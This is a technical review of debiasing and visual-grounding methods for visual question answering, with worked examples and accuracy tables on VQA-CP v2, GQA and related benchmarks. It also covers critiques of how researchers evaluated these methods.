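By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to P(v|a,q), the likelihood of the photograph under each answer. For example, a murky photograph might be four times as likely to come from a black plate as from a white one. The prior favors white by four to one, so the best estimate is even odds. The main model alone gives "black" 80%, as though white and black plates were equally common. Removing the bias model changes almost nothing when the photograph is clear, because the likelihood then outweighs the prior, but it reduces accuracy on murky photographs wherever the old prior still holds.

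In Clark and colleagues' runs, the product raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.18% to 39.93%. One possible reason is that the main model must also cancel the bias model's mistakes. The bias model for VQA received only the question type, one of 65, and questions of the type "Is this a" are usually answered "no". For "Is this a photo or painting?", the main model has to lower the score of "no" enough to offset the bias model, and it keeps doing so after the bias model is removed.

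Clark and colleagues showed this effect on a text task with three possible labels. They added a word that usually matched the correct label, and a second marker that showed when the word was random. In those cases, an unbiased model would assign an average probability of 33% to the label that matched the word. The model trained with the product assigned 22.5%, so it had learned to treat the word as evidence against that label.

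### Learned-Mixin

Clark and colleagues' answer was to let the main model set how much the bias model counts for each example. In this method, Learned-Mixin, the combined prediction becomes

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g,

where g is a number that the model computes from the question and the photograph, and which cannot be negative. In the plate example, g = 0 leaves the combined prediction at 0.5 for "white", g = 1 gives 0.8 as before, and g = 2 gives 0.94. When the bias model is likely to be wrong, the main model can switch it off instead of learning to oppose it. In the text experiment, the average probability of the label named by the random word returned to 34.5%.

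On VQA-CP v2, UpDn's accuracy rose to 48.69%. The learned values of g also make sense. g was 5.61 for a training example with the question "How many animals?" and the answer "2", the bias model's first choice, and 0.17 for one with a photograph of 17 birds.

Learned-Mixin has a loophole, since the model can set g to zero everywhere and learn the prior itself. The version with an entropy penalty, Learned-Mixin +H, closes it by adding

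w × H(b^g)

to the loss, where H is the entropy of the bias model's rescaled prediction and w is a fixed weight. For the plate, this entropy is 0.69 nats at g = 0, 0.50 at g = 1 and 0.22 at g = 2, so ignoring the bias model becomes expensive. Accuracy rose again, to 52.05%. Clark and colleagues chose w by its results on the test set, because VQA-CP has no separate validation set, and they flag this as an important caveat.

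### RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, had proposed a similar method a few months earlier. RUBi (Reducing Unimodal Biases) multiplies the main model's raw score for each answer, before the scores become probabilities, by a mask that depends only on the question:

masked score(a) = f(a) × σ(m(a)).

Here f(a) is the main model's score, m(a) is the question-only branch's score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

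Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the mask for "What color is the banana?" is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for other colors. In Cadene and colleagues' illustration, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" for a yellow banana from 0.8 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. The gradient on the main model's score for "yellow" shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.05, because the mask also multiplies the gradient. For a green banana, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. Training therefore concentrates on the bananas that the question-only model gets wrong.

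Cadene and colleagues train the branch together with the main model, and the two share a question encoder. A second loss trains the branch to answer from the question, but the gradient of this loss stops before the encoder, so the loss does not directly train the encoder to reproduce the prior. They remove the branch after training.

RUBi raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.74% to 44.23% and SAN's from 24.96% to 37.63%. Its best result, 47.11%, came from the researchers' own base model, later known as S-MRL, which scored 38.46% without RUBi. A simpler method, sampling the training questions so that every answer was equally frequent within its question type, achieved part of this gain, raising the same base model to 42.11%.

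Cadene and colleagues also trained models on the original VQA data and measured the correlation between the image regions the models attended to and the regions people had marked as relevant. RUBi changed the correlation from 0.431 to 0.443 for their own model and from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn. The higher score on VQA-CP therefore did not come with a clear improvement in which regions the models attended to.

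This kind of method doesn't require a question-only network, because the prior can be counted from the training data. *AdaVQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2021) uses a loss that subtracts a margin from each answer's score, equal to 1 minus the answer's share of its question type in the training data. If "white" made up 80% of the answers and "black" 20%, "white" would lose 0.2 and "black" 0.8. This favors frequent answers during training, much as a product of experts does, so the main model gains less from learning the prior. UpDn's accuracy rose from 40.79% to 54.67% with this loss, but stayed at about 41% when every answer had the same margin.

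### CF-VQA: subtracting the prior at test time

RUBi and Learned-Mixin discard the question-only model after training. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) argue that this also discards useful context, such as knowing that a "what color" question calls for a color. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the question-only branch and subtracts its influence when the model answers.

CF-VQA trains three branches together. For each answer, one produces a score z_q from the question, another a score z_v from the photograph, and a third a score z_k from both. The more accurate of its two versions combines them as

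ln σ(z_q + z_v + z_k).

At test time, the model also computes what the score would have been with the question alone. A learned constant c, the same for every answer, replaces the two scores that need the photograph. The final score is

ln σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − ln σ(z_q + 2c).

In causal inference terms, the first term gives the *total effect* of the question and photograph, and the second gives the *direct effect* of the question. Subtracting the second from the first cancels their shared no-input baseline and leaves the *total indirect effect*.

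Suppose z_q is 2 for "white" and 0 for "black", the other two branches add 0 for "white" and 1 for "black", and c is 0. The first term is −0.13 for "white" and −0.31 for "black", so an ordinary model would answer "white". The question alone gives −0.13 for "white" and −0.69 for "black". Subtracting these scores leaves 0 for "white" and 0.38 for "black", so the model answers "black".

This formula cancels the prior and also gives the same positive evidence more weight when the question makes an answer unlikely. If the photograph added 1 to both answers, for example, "white" would end with 0.08 and "black" still with 0.38. This helps on VQA-CP, where answers that were common in training are rare in the test, even if the model reads the photograph no better.

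Niu and colleagues also measured how much the subtraction itself contributes. UpDn trained with the three branches scored 47.29% when it answered from z_k alone and 53.55% with the subtraction. Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 72.26% to 91.15%. Accuracy on questions that ask for neither "yes", "no" nor a number rose from 43.74% to 44.97%.

The result also depends heavily on the constants used in place of missing input. With S-MRL as the base model, the uniform constant gave an accuracy of 55.05%. When Niu and colleagues made the constants follow the training distribution of answers instead, accuracy fell to 38.06%, slightly below the untreated model.

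They also showed that RUBi and Learned-Mixin fit the same framework, as methods that remove the question's contribution entirely at test time. Replacing RUBi's test-time score with the total indirect effect required one extra learned parameter and raised its accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%.

### Altered photographs and questions

The alternative is to change the training data by adding examples in which the usual answer is wrong. VQA v2 had done this with real photographs that workers picked by hand. Later methods generated the examples automatically, in effect turning the withheld-evidence and swapped-evidence tests into training data.

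Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, removed the evidence. For a photograph of a man in a green tie and a question about the tie's color, their method, CSS, works as follows:

1. It selects objects whose names are close in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. It measures how strongly each object's features affect the probability of the correct answer, and picks the most influential ones, here the tie.
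3. It runs the model on these objects alone. If the model answers "green", they probably contain the evidence.
4. It removes them from the original and trains the model on what is left, with "green" no longer counted as correct.

A similar procedure hides the most influential word in the question, such as "tie". Nobody has to write new answers, but the labels depend on the model's estimate of what matters, which may be poor early in training.

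CSS alone raised UpDn's accuracy only slightly, from 39.68% to 41.16%, but it raised the accuracy of UpDn with Learned-Mixin +H from 52.45% to 58.95%. Training a model not to answer "green" when the tie is missing from the photograph is apparently not enough to overcome its preference for common answers.

In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) altered photographs and questions, usually in ways that changed the answer. They erased objects from photographs and filled the gaps with an image-generating network, or inverted an object's colors. Erasing two of five people changes the answer to "How many people are there?" to "three". Erasing every object that a yes-or-no question asks about changes "yes" to "no". In questions, they inserted "not", or replaced or masked a key word. Replacing "lady" with "cat" in "Is the lady holding the baby?" made the answer "no". When masking left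 the exact answer unknown, they used a category, such as "color", as the label.

This produced about 680,000 new examples, 72% with altered questions and 28% with altered photographs. Adding them to the training data, with no other change, raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.74% to 50.16% and that of LXMERT, a larger model pretrained on images and text, from 46.23% to 59.69%.

The full method adds three training components. One places answers with similar meanings close together, another teaches the model which answers suit each question type, and the third makes the model's answer change as the correct answer does. With all three, UpDn reached 61.72% and LXMERT 69.52%. LXMERT scored 67.92% with altered questions alone and 64.85% with altered photographs alone, so most of the improvement did not require new visual evidence.

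Combining MUTANT with Learned-Mixin +H lowered UpDn's accuracy to 55.38%. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that Learned-Mixin +H also removes useful links between questions and answers, such as the one between "What sport" and the names of sports. Alternatively, the altered examples may have already weakened the prior, so that adding Learned-Mixin +H overcorrected.

### Published accuracies

The base model matters when comparing these methods. RUBi achieved its best-known score, 47.11%, with S-MRL as the base model. The gap between that score and the one for adversarial regularization on UpDn halves when RUBi also uses UpDn. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2. Some figures differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

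| Base model | Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | Ordinary training | 24.96% | 38.35% | 11.14% | 21.74% |
| SAN | Adversarial regularization | 33.29% | 56.65% | 15.22% | 26.02% |
| SAN | RUBi | 37.63% | 59.49% | 13.71% | 32.74% |
| UpDn | Ordinary training | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% |
| UpDn | Adversarial regularization | 41.17% | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% |
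| UpDn | RUBi | 44.23% | 67.05% | 17.48% | 39.61% |
| UpDn | Learned-Mixin | 48.78% | 72.78% | 14.61% | 45.58% |
| UpDn | Learned-Mixin +H | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% |
| UpDn | CF-VQA | 53.55% | 91.15% | 13.03% | 44.97% |
| UpDn | AdaVQA | 54.67% | 72.47% | 53.81% | 45.58% |
| UpDn | CSS with Learned-Mixin +H | 58.95% | 84.37% | 49.42% | 48.21% |
| UpDn | MUTANT | 61.72% | 88.90% | 49.68% | 50.78% |
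| S-MRL | Ordinary training | 38.46% | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% |
| S-MRL | RUBi | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% |
| S-MRL | CF-VQA | 55.05% | 90.61% | 21.50% | 45.61% |
| LXMERT | Ordinary training | 46.23% | 42.84% | 18.91% | 55.51% |
| LXMERT | MUTANT | 69.52% | 93.15% | 67.17% | 57.78% |

On UpDn, the best method gained 22 points overall but less than 5 on "other" questions, and five of the eight methods did worse on these than ordinary training. The large gains were on yes-or-no questions and, for some methods, number questions. A yes-or-no question has only two plausible answers, so lowering the score of the usual one raises the other, whatever the photograph shows. This rarely helps with "other" questions, because a model that stops answering "white" still has to find the right color.

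Niu and colleagues object to ranking CSS and MUTANT alongside the other methods. VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model can learn from skewed data without adopting the skew, and CSS and MUTANT change the skew by generating new examples. The objection is fair as a criticism of the benchmark rankings, but a developer who only wants a better model has no reason to avoid extra data.

### A bias known in advance

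All the methods that use a question-only model assume that their designers already know what the bias is and that a model of the question can capture it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and their other experiments show how much this knowledge helps. One used a reading test in which each passage contains a decoy sentence that resembles the question. With a bias-only model that chose sentences by the words they shared with the question, Learned-Mixin +H raised the main model's score from 42.54 to 48.30. The decoys never repeat the question's numbers or pronouns. When the researchers made the bias-only model ignore numbers and pronouns, the score rose to 51.84.

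For VQA-CP, the method designers knew the bias almost perfectly, since the priors change by question type and the bias-only model in Learned-Mixin receives exactly that type. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney and colleagues list most methods of the time, including adversarial regularization, RUBi and Learned-Mixin, as relying on how the split was built. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues agree that this reliance made progress seem greater than it was.

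CSS and MUTANT do not require knowing which answers are common, and Gokhale and colleagues stress that MUTANT uses no information about the test distribution. But both methods still depend on their designers' decisions about which edits should change the answer, and the words of the question largely determine what gets edited.

These fixes may not correct shortcuts that rely on the photograph. For example, a model might answer "surfing" whenever it detects a beach, even if the man in the photograph is flying a kite. The question "What is the man doing?" does not reveal the beach, so a question-only model cannot predict this mistake, and subtracting its predictions will not correct it.

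## Fixes that teach the model where to look

In 2019, two groups tried training models to base their answers on the parts of a photograph that people consider relevant. In principle, this should discourage guessing from the background as well as from the question.

Much of the guidance came from VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps. It records which regions of a blurred photograph people sharpened to answer a question about it.

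### Sensitivity to a region

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained UpDn's attention weights to match human attention maps, but accuracy on VQA-CP v2 stayed about the same, at 39.37% against 39.49% without this training. The network's later layers can still produce an answer that depends little on the objects with high attention weights. The researchers also masked objects one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights.

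A measure based on gradients had a correlation of 0.48. It estimates how much the score of an answer would change if the numbers describing a region changed slightly:

sensitivity(a, r) = Σᵢ ∂f(a)/∂rᵢ,

where f(a) is the model's score for answer a, and rᵢ is the i-th number describing region r. Suppose three numbers describe the plate, and the derivatives of the score for "black" are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The sensitivity is 0.4, so raising all three numbers by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.004. The sum can mislead, because derivatives of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel out even though both numbers matter.

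### HINT

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), the method that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed, trains a model to rank regions by sensitivity in the same order as people rank them by importance. The human importance of a region is

average attention inside / (average attention inside + average attention outside).

Suppose people rank the plate above the table and the table above the window, but the model's sensitivities for the correct answer are 0.1 for the plate, 0.4 for the table and 0.2 for the window. The model ranks the plate last instead of first, so two pairs are in the wrong order. The ranking loss adds their gaps, 0.3 and 0.1, to give 0.4. Training reduces this loss together with the ordinary loss for wrong answers. Since the sensitivities depend on every layer between the region and the answer, the ranking loss can change the later layers too.

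Human maps covered only about 6% of the VQA data, yet HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.49% to 46.73%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 45.21% to 67.27%, and on "other" questions from 42.98% to 45.88%. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human importance rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak.

### SCR

HINT uses only the correct answer's sensitivities, but a wrong answer can also depend on the right region. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives an example in which a man is eating a banana. UpDn answers "hot dog", which is much more common than "banana" as a training answer, even though the banana region affects that answer most.

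Their method, SCR, works as follows:

1. It selects six objects that are likely to matter, using human attention maps, people's written explanations of the answer, or just the nouns in the question and answer.
2. It finds the selected object that most influences the correct answer, and penalizes the model if any object outside the selection has more influence.
3. It takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and penalizes those that are more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer is.

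If the sensitivity to the banana is 0.5 for "hot dog" and 0.3 for "banana", the last penalty is proportional to the difference, 0.2. The penalty is smaller when the wrong answer is close in meaning to the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

With written explanations, SCR raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.7% to 49.5%, using loss weights that Wu and Mooney compared on the test data. A wrong answer was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was on 19.6% of test questions, down from 35.5%.

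SCR still scored 48.5% when the cues came only from the nouns in the question and answer. Those cues covered little more than half of the objects that the human sources picked out, so the accuracy of the cues did not seem to matter much.

### The same gains from meaningless cues

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether it mattered at all. They trained UpDn in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it with HINT or SCR using four kinds of cues:

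- relevant regions, from human attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR;
- irrelevant regions, obtained by replacing each importance score s with 1 − s;
- fixed random regions, with scores drawn once between 0 and 1;
- re-drawn random regions, with new scores for every pass through the data.

The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP v2 over five runs. Without either method, UpDn scored 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on the training set.

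| Cues | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| Fixed random | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Re-drawn random | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.6% |

The model gained eight or nine points whether it learned to rely on the plate, on everything except the plate, or on regions that changed with every pass.

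To test for significance, the researchers drew 5,000 subsets of the test questions and compared average accuracies with Welch's t-test, which allows groups to have different variances. Every version differed significantly from the baseline, but no two versions of the same method differed significantly from each other (p ≥ 0.3). High p-values don't prove that the versions are equal, but the differences were at most 0.2 points, so any benefit from better cues was tiny compared with the overall gain.

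Shrestha and colleagues also measured overlap, the share of test questions that two models both got right or both got wrong. HINT with relevant cues had an overlap of 90% to 92% with the versions that used meaningless cues, and 84% with the baseline. For SCR, the overlap was 89% to 92% with the meaningless-cue versions and 86% with the baseline. The three versions of HINT with meaningless cues overlapped more with one another, at 94% to 97%. The relevant cues therefore changed some answers, but they didn't raise overall accuracy.

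The falls in training accuracy suggest that the gain came from weakening the learned prior, which should lower accuracy on the training set and raise it on the VQA-CP test set. On ordinary VQA v2 data, where the prior still holds, relevant cues lowered UpDn's validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQA v2, but they had fine-tuned on the whole training set, including questions without human maps.

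Yes-or-no questions fit this explanation, since "no" is the more common answer in the VQA-CP v2 training set and "yes" in the test set. HINT raised accuracy on these questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with relevant cues, and to 66.9% with fixed random ones.

SCR's overall accuracy was equal with relevant and random cues, but its results differed by question type. With relevant cues, it scored higher on "other" questions (48.0% against 45.1%) and lower on yes-or-no questions (70.3% against 74.7%). Relevant cues may have helped a little on "other" questions, where they should help most, but the evidence is weak because the significance tests covered only overall accuracy.

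### Pushing every answer towards zero

If the gain came from weakening the prior, a method with no cues at all should produce it too. Shrestha and colleagues added a *regularizer*, a term in the loss that restrains what a model learns:

loss = BCE(p, correct answers) + λ × BCE(p, 0).

Here p is the list of probabilities for all possible answers. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The second term pushes every probability towards zero, including the correct answer's.

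This raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 48.9% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a fixed 1% of the training data, and to 48.2% when they used all of it. Training accuracy fell to 78.0% and 75.7%, respectively, less than with most versions of HINT and SCR.

It is not obvious why this loss favors rare answers. If "white" is correct 80% of the time and "black" 20%, the best probabilities with λ = 1 are 0.4 and 0.1, so "white" still ranks first. But the extra downward pull on each answer's score equals that answer's current probability, so at first the pull is four times as strong on "white". The gain may therefore depend on stopping before the model settles, and Shrestha and colleagues report accuracy after the eighth pass.

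### Correct answers without grounding

Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding directly, with the share of answers that were "correctly predicted but improperly grounded" (CPIG):

CPIG = correct answers with improper grounding / all correct answers.

An answer counts as improperly grounded if the image region it is most sensitive to is not among the three that human annotations rank as most relevant. With relevant cues, 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's were improperly grounded (CPIG). The two figures are not directly comparable because the annotations were attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR.

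Both methods had a lower CPIG with relevant cues than with meaningless ones. The relevant cues therefore improved grounding somewhat, but did not raise overall accuracy.

The gains on VQA-CP v2 therefore did not depend on what the cues showed, and probably came from weakening the learned prior. Grounding may still be useful. Most correct answers remained ungrounded even with the best cues, so the experiment could not show what a well-grounded model would achieve. Shrestha and colleagues still considered grounding worth pursuing, and recommended reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy.

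### When grounding does help

A later method passed the test that HINT and SCR had failed. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined four goals in training. The model should:

- answer correctly from the relevant objects alone;
- be unsure when it has only irrelevant objects;
- have no sensitivity to irrelevant objects;
- match human importance in its sensitivities.

The VisFIS paper tested UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact annotations of the relevant objects. On out-of-distribution questions, VisFIS scored 43.78%, compared with 36.80% for ordinary training and 39.08% for the best method without human cues, which also trained on random subsets of the objects. With random cues, VisFIS scored 33.28%. VisFIS also beat the methods without human cues on two datasets of real photographs, by smaller margins. HINT and SCR did not reliably beat them on any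 of the three datasets.

Grounding is also difficult to measure, because a model's sensitivity to a region may not reflect how it reached its answer. Ying and colleagues found that a close match between the model's sensitivities and human judgments of importance correlated with correct answers only when the sensitivities were *faithful*, meaning that keeping or removing the highest-ranked regions affected the model's confidence as expected.

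*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) measures grounding by changing the input instead of using sensitivities. Suppose a model answers "black" to a question about a plate's color. The paper's measure, FPVG, counts the answer as grounded if the model still answers "black" when given only the plate, and answers something else when given only the irrelevant objects. This is a withheld-evidence test applied to parts of a photograph. It can fail when annotations are incomplete. If a question is about the color of a soccer team's jerseys and the annotation marks only one player, the color is still visible on the teammates after that player is removed.

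On GQA, a dataset of real photographs with annotated objects, 25.44% of UpDn's answers were grounded by this measure. VisFIS raised the share to 32.58%, but HINT raised it only to 26.03%, so experiments with HINT hardly tested whether better grounding helps.

Grounding was also more closely linked to accuracy when the priors changed. Reich and colleagues report ratios of correct to incorrect answers for UpDn, which imply that about 57% of its grounded answers and 53% of its ungrounded ones were correct in-distribution, compared with about 44% and 30% out of distribution. These figures don't prove that grounding caused the difference, because the model may be more likely to both ground its answer and get it right when a question is easy.

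Earlier methods gave weak results partly because the object detector often missed what the question was about. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only about 30% of their GQA training questions came with correct descriptions of every relevant object. If the detector mislabels a cow, a cue pointing to the cow's location teaches the model to link "cow" with the wrong description.

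Reich and Schultz corrected the descriptions in the training data and used cues that matched both an object's location and its identity. They then tested UpDn on out-of-distribution questions for which the detector had found everything relevant:

| Method | Original training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 55.92% | 62.54% |
| Attention supervision | 55.25% | 66.17% |
| HINT | 54.83% | 64.17% |
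| SCR | 56.13% | 64.34% |
| VisFIS | 57.60% | 68.84% |

With corrected data, all four methods outperformed training without cues, including attention supervision, which had failed in 2019. But the researchers found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. They note that its annotations are sparser and that its questions often require common sense, so it is less clear which objects are relevant.

The test questions must also require grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that a correct answer should require both grounding and reasoning. Better grounding may therefore not raise accuracy if the reasoning is poor, and higher accuracy is evidence of grounding only if shortcuts fail. Shortcuts can still succeed on VQA-CP v2. Of the test questions Reich and Schultz examined, UpDn answered about 14% correctly with grounding and about 36% correctly without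 it.

They therefore built a swapped-evidence test from GQA questions whose answer is an object. If the answer was "cat", they replaced the cat's description in the model's input with that of another animal, such as a dog or bird, and counted the new animal as the correct answer. UpDn scored 16.27% on the altered inputs after ordinary training and 64.36% after training on corrected descriptions, although the distribution of training answers was the same in both cases. After training on corrected descriptions, it gave correct but ungrounded answers to only about 3% of the altered questions. The inputs were word-based descriptions of objects, so the result may not carry over to models that process the photograph itself.

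### The control for any kind of guidance

The experiment with random cues can test any method that adds guidance to training. Researchers repeat the training with the same examples, loss and number of steps, but make the guidance meaningless. Any gain that remains did not come from the content of the guidance. Meaningless guidance can also do harm, as it did with VisFIS, so the method should also beat the best training without guidance.

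Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, ran such a control on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about medical scans and to draw boxes around organs, using either true boxes or shuffled ones. Training with true boxes taught the model to locate organs. The average overlap between its boxes and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.39, compared with 0.02 after training with shuffled boxes. But the true boxes did not clearly improve its answers. Its accuracy was higher than with shuffled boxes on open-ended questions (83.0% vs. 80.3%) and lower on closed ones (78.4% vs. 79.7%).

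Showing a model only the correct region of an image can make its answers less accurate. When the researchers cropped scans to the correct box, accuracy on closed questions fell for all four frontier models they tested, by 0.9 to 18.0 points. They suspect that cropping removed useful context, but they did not test this separately from other effects of cropping.

*Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) applied a similar control while the model was answering questions about fine visual detail, rather than during training. Accuracy rose when the model received boxes around the relevant regions and fell when the boxes were random. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.2% with boxes it had drawn itself and 93.7% with the correct ones.

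## What the benchmark gains were worth

By 2020, debiasing methods had raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from about 40% to more than 50%. The experiment with random cues had cast doubt on how much HINT and SCR contributed to this gain. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues extended that doubt to most methods designed for the benchmark. They called this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

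### Three faults in the use of VQA-CP

The first fault was that methods exploited the benchmark's predictable data split. Answers that are common in the training set tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a method can gain accuracy by steering the model away from the usual training answer, whatever the photograph shows.

The second fault was that most researchers used the test set to choose their models. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so they used test accuracy to decide how strong to make a penalty or when to stop training. This does more harm than on an ordinary benchmark, because the test set is supposed to represent unseen conditions. Researchers could find the settings that best exploited the inverse frequencies by trial and error, even if they had no intention of exploiting them.

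The third fault was in the check for side effects. A useful model must also work on data like its training data, and most researchers measured this on VQA v2. For that test they trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly spread, so the two accuracies they reported came from two different models.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, later checked 16 methods for these faults. They found the first and second faults in 14 methods each, and the third in 15. Only HINT and SCR did not have the first fault.

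### Baselines that exploit the faults

Teney and colleagues built several baselines that they said had no practical use, to show how much these faults could raise benchmark scores. They also held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set to test the same trained model on both familiar and unfamiliar priors.

The simplest baseline picks an answer at random, weighting each answer by its frequency in the training data for that question type. A second version weights each answer by the inverse of that frequency. If 80% of the training answers are "no" and 20% are "yes", the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, so this version answers "yes" 80% of the time. If "yes" is correct for 80% of the test questions, it is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 32% for the version that doesn't invert.

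Another baseline is an ordinary UpDn model that gives its second-most-probable answer instead of its top one. The last baseline adds a *random-image penalty* to UpDn's training. Each question appears a second time with an image from another question, and the loss increases by λ times the probability that the model gives to the original correct answer with the wrong image.

| Method | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Held-out, all | Retrained on VQA v2, all |
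|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 37.62% | 31.98% |
| Random answers, inverted | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 24.35% | 27.52% |
| UpDn | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 64.73% | 59.93% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 30.90% | 31.84% |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 59.28% | 59.22% |
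| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 54.24% | 57.24% |

Inverted guessing, which uses neither the photograph nor most of the question, beat every published method in the comparison on yes-or-no and number questions. Learned-Mixin, for example, had scored 72.78% on yes-or-no questions and 14.61% on number questions. Inverted guessing failed on the "other" questions because they have too many possible answers.

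Masking the top answer nearly doubled UpDn's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. (The scores before and after masking add up to more than 100% because both "yes" and "no" can earn credit when the ten people who answered disagreed.)

A simple classifier can tell yes-or-no, number and "other" questions apart more than 99% of the time, so anyone could use inverted guessing on the first two kinds and ordinary UpDn on the third. The scores in the table imply that the three kinds make up about 29%, 15% and 56% of the test questions respectively. With those shares, the combination would score about 56% overall. Of the published UpDn results in the table of fixes above, only CSS with Learned-Mixin +H and MUTANT are higher.

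### Why the retrained copy hid the loss

The random-image penalty, which resembles the published methods most closely, scored 55.37%, apparently a large improvement, but the same model's score on the held-out questions fell 10.5 points, from 64.73% to 54.24%. The usual check, on a copy retrained on VQA v2, showed a loss of only 2.7 points.

The penalty's arithmetic explains the difference. With a random photograph, the model has only the question to go on. If the correct answer is "no" for 80% of such questions and "yes" for 20%, the average penalty is proportional to

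0.8 × p("no") + 0.2 × p("yes").

The penalty is smallest when the model puts all its probability on "yes". It therefore rewards the model for adopting the opposite prior, rather than only removing the original one. The ordinary loss on the real photographs counteracts this, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. If the answers are split evenly, there is no prior to reverse, and the penalty is the same whichever answer the model prefers. VQA v2 is closer to an even split.

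Random guessing shows the same pattern. Inverting the frequencies lowered yes-or-no accuracy from 70.10% to 55.36% on the held-out VQA-CP questions. When the baseline used VQA v2 for both training and testing, yes-or-no accuracy fell only from 65.55% to 64.11%.

### The part of the gain that survived

"Other" questions are much harder to answer by inverting a prior, so Teney and colleagues also trained and tested models on them alone. With λ = 4, the random-image penalty raised UpDn's test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered its held-out accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. With λ = 12, the test gain shrank to 0.24 points and the held-out loss grew to 5.87 points. A moderate penalty may therefore have improved generalization a little, but the setting that maximized overall accuracy had mostly reversed the prior.

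Two of Teney's earlier methods did better on these questions. *Unshuffling*, which divides the training data into groups and looks for patterns that hold in all of them, gained 4.73 points on the test set and lost 0.76 on held-out data. But it worked best when the groups followed the question types, so it also relied on knowledge of how the split was made. *Gradient supervision*, which learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, gained about 1.4 points on both sets.

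These small differences should be treated with some caution because the experiments with the new baselines still used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, a practice Teney and colleagues themselves call flawed. A conference reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* also asked for significance tests.

Teney and colleagues did not want researchers to abandon VQA-CP. They recommended that researchers:

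- test the same trained model in-distribution and out-of-distribution, using 8,000 held-out training questions for the former;
- concentrate on "other" questions;
- tune baselines as carefully as the proposed method, and average small gains over several runs;
- check that a penalty's effect grows with its strength.

They suggested that future benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of shift, use more than one summary score, and contain examples in which a small change to the question or image changes the answer.

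### GQA-OOD: rare answers in natural data

Inverting the prior should not help on a test that leaves the training data unchanged and scores unusual cases separately. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, built such a test, GQA-OOD, from the GQA dataset. They grouped questions by context, such as questions about objects on walls, and kept the groups whose answers were unevenly distributed. Within each group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer. If four answers occur 60, 20, 15 and 5 times, the average is 25 and the cutoff is 30, so the last three answers are rare.

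The test can detect a learned prior that has little effect on overall accuracy. Training UpDn on the raw GQA data instead of a balanced selection lowered its overall accuracy only from 60.7% to 59.8%. But its accuracy on rare answers fell from 45.4% to 41.9%, and from 24.6% to 18.3% under the strictest definition of "rare".

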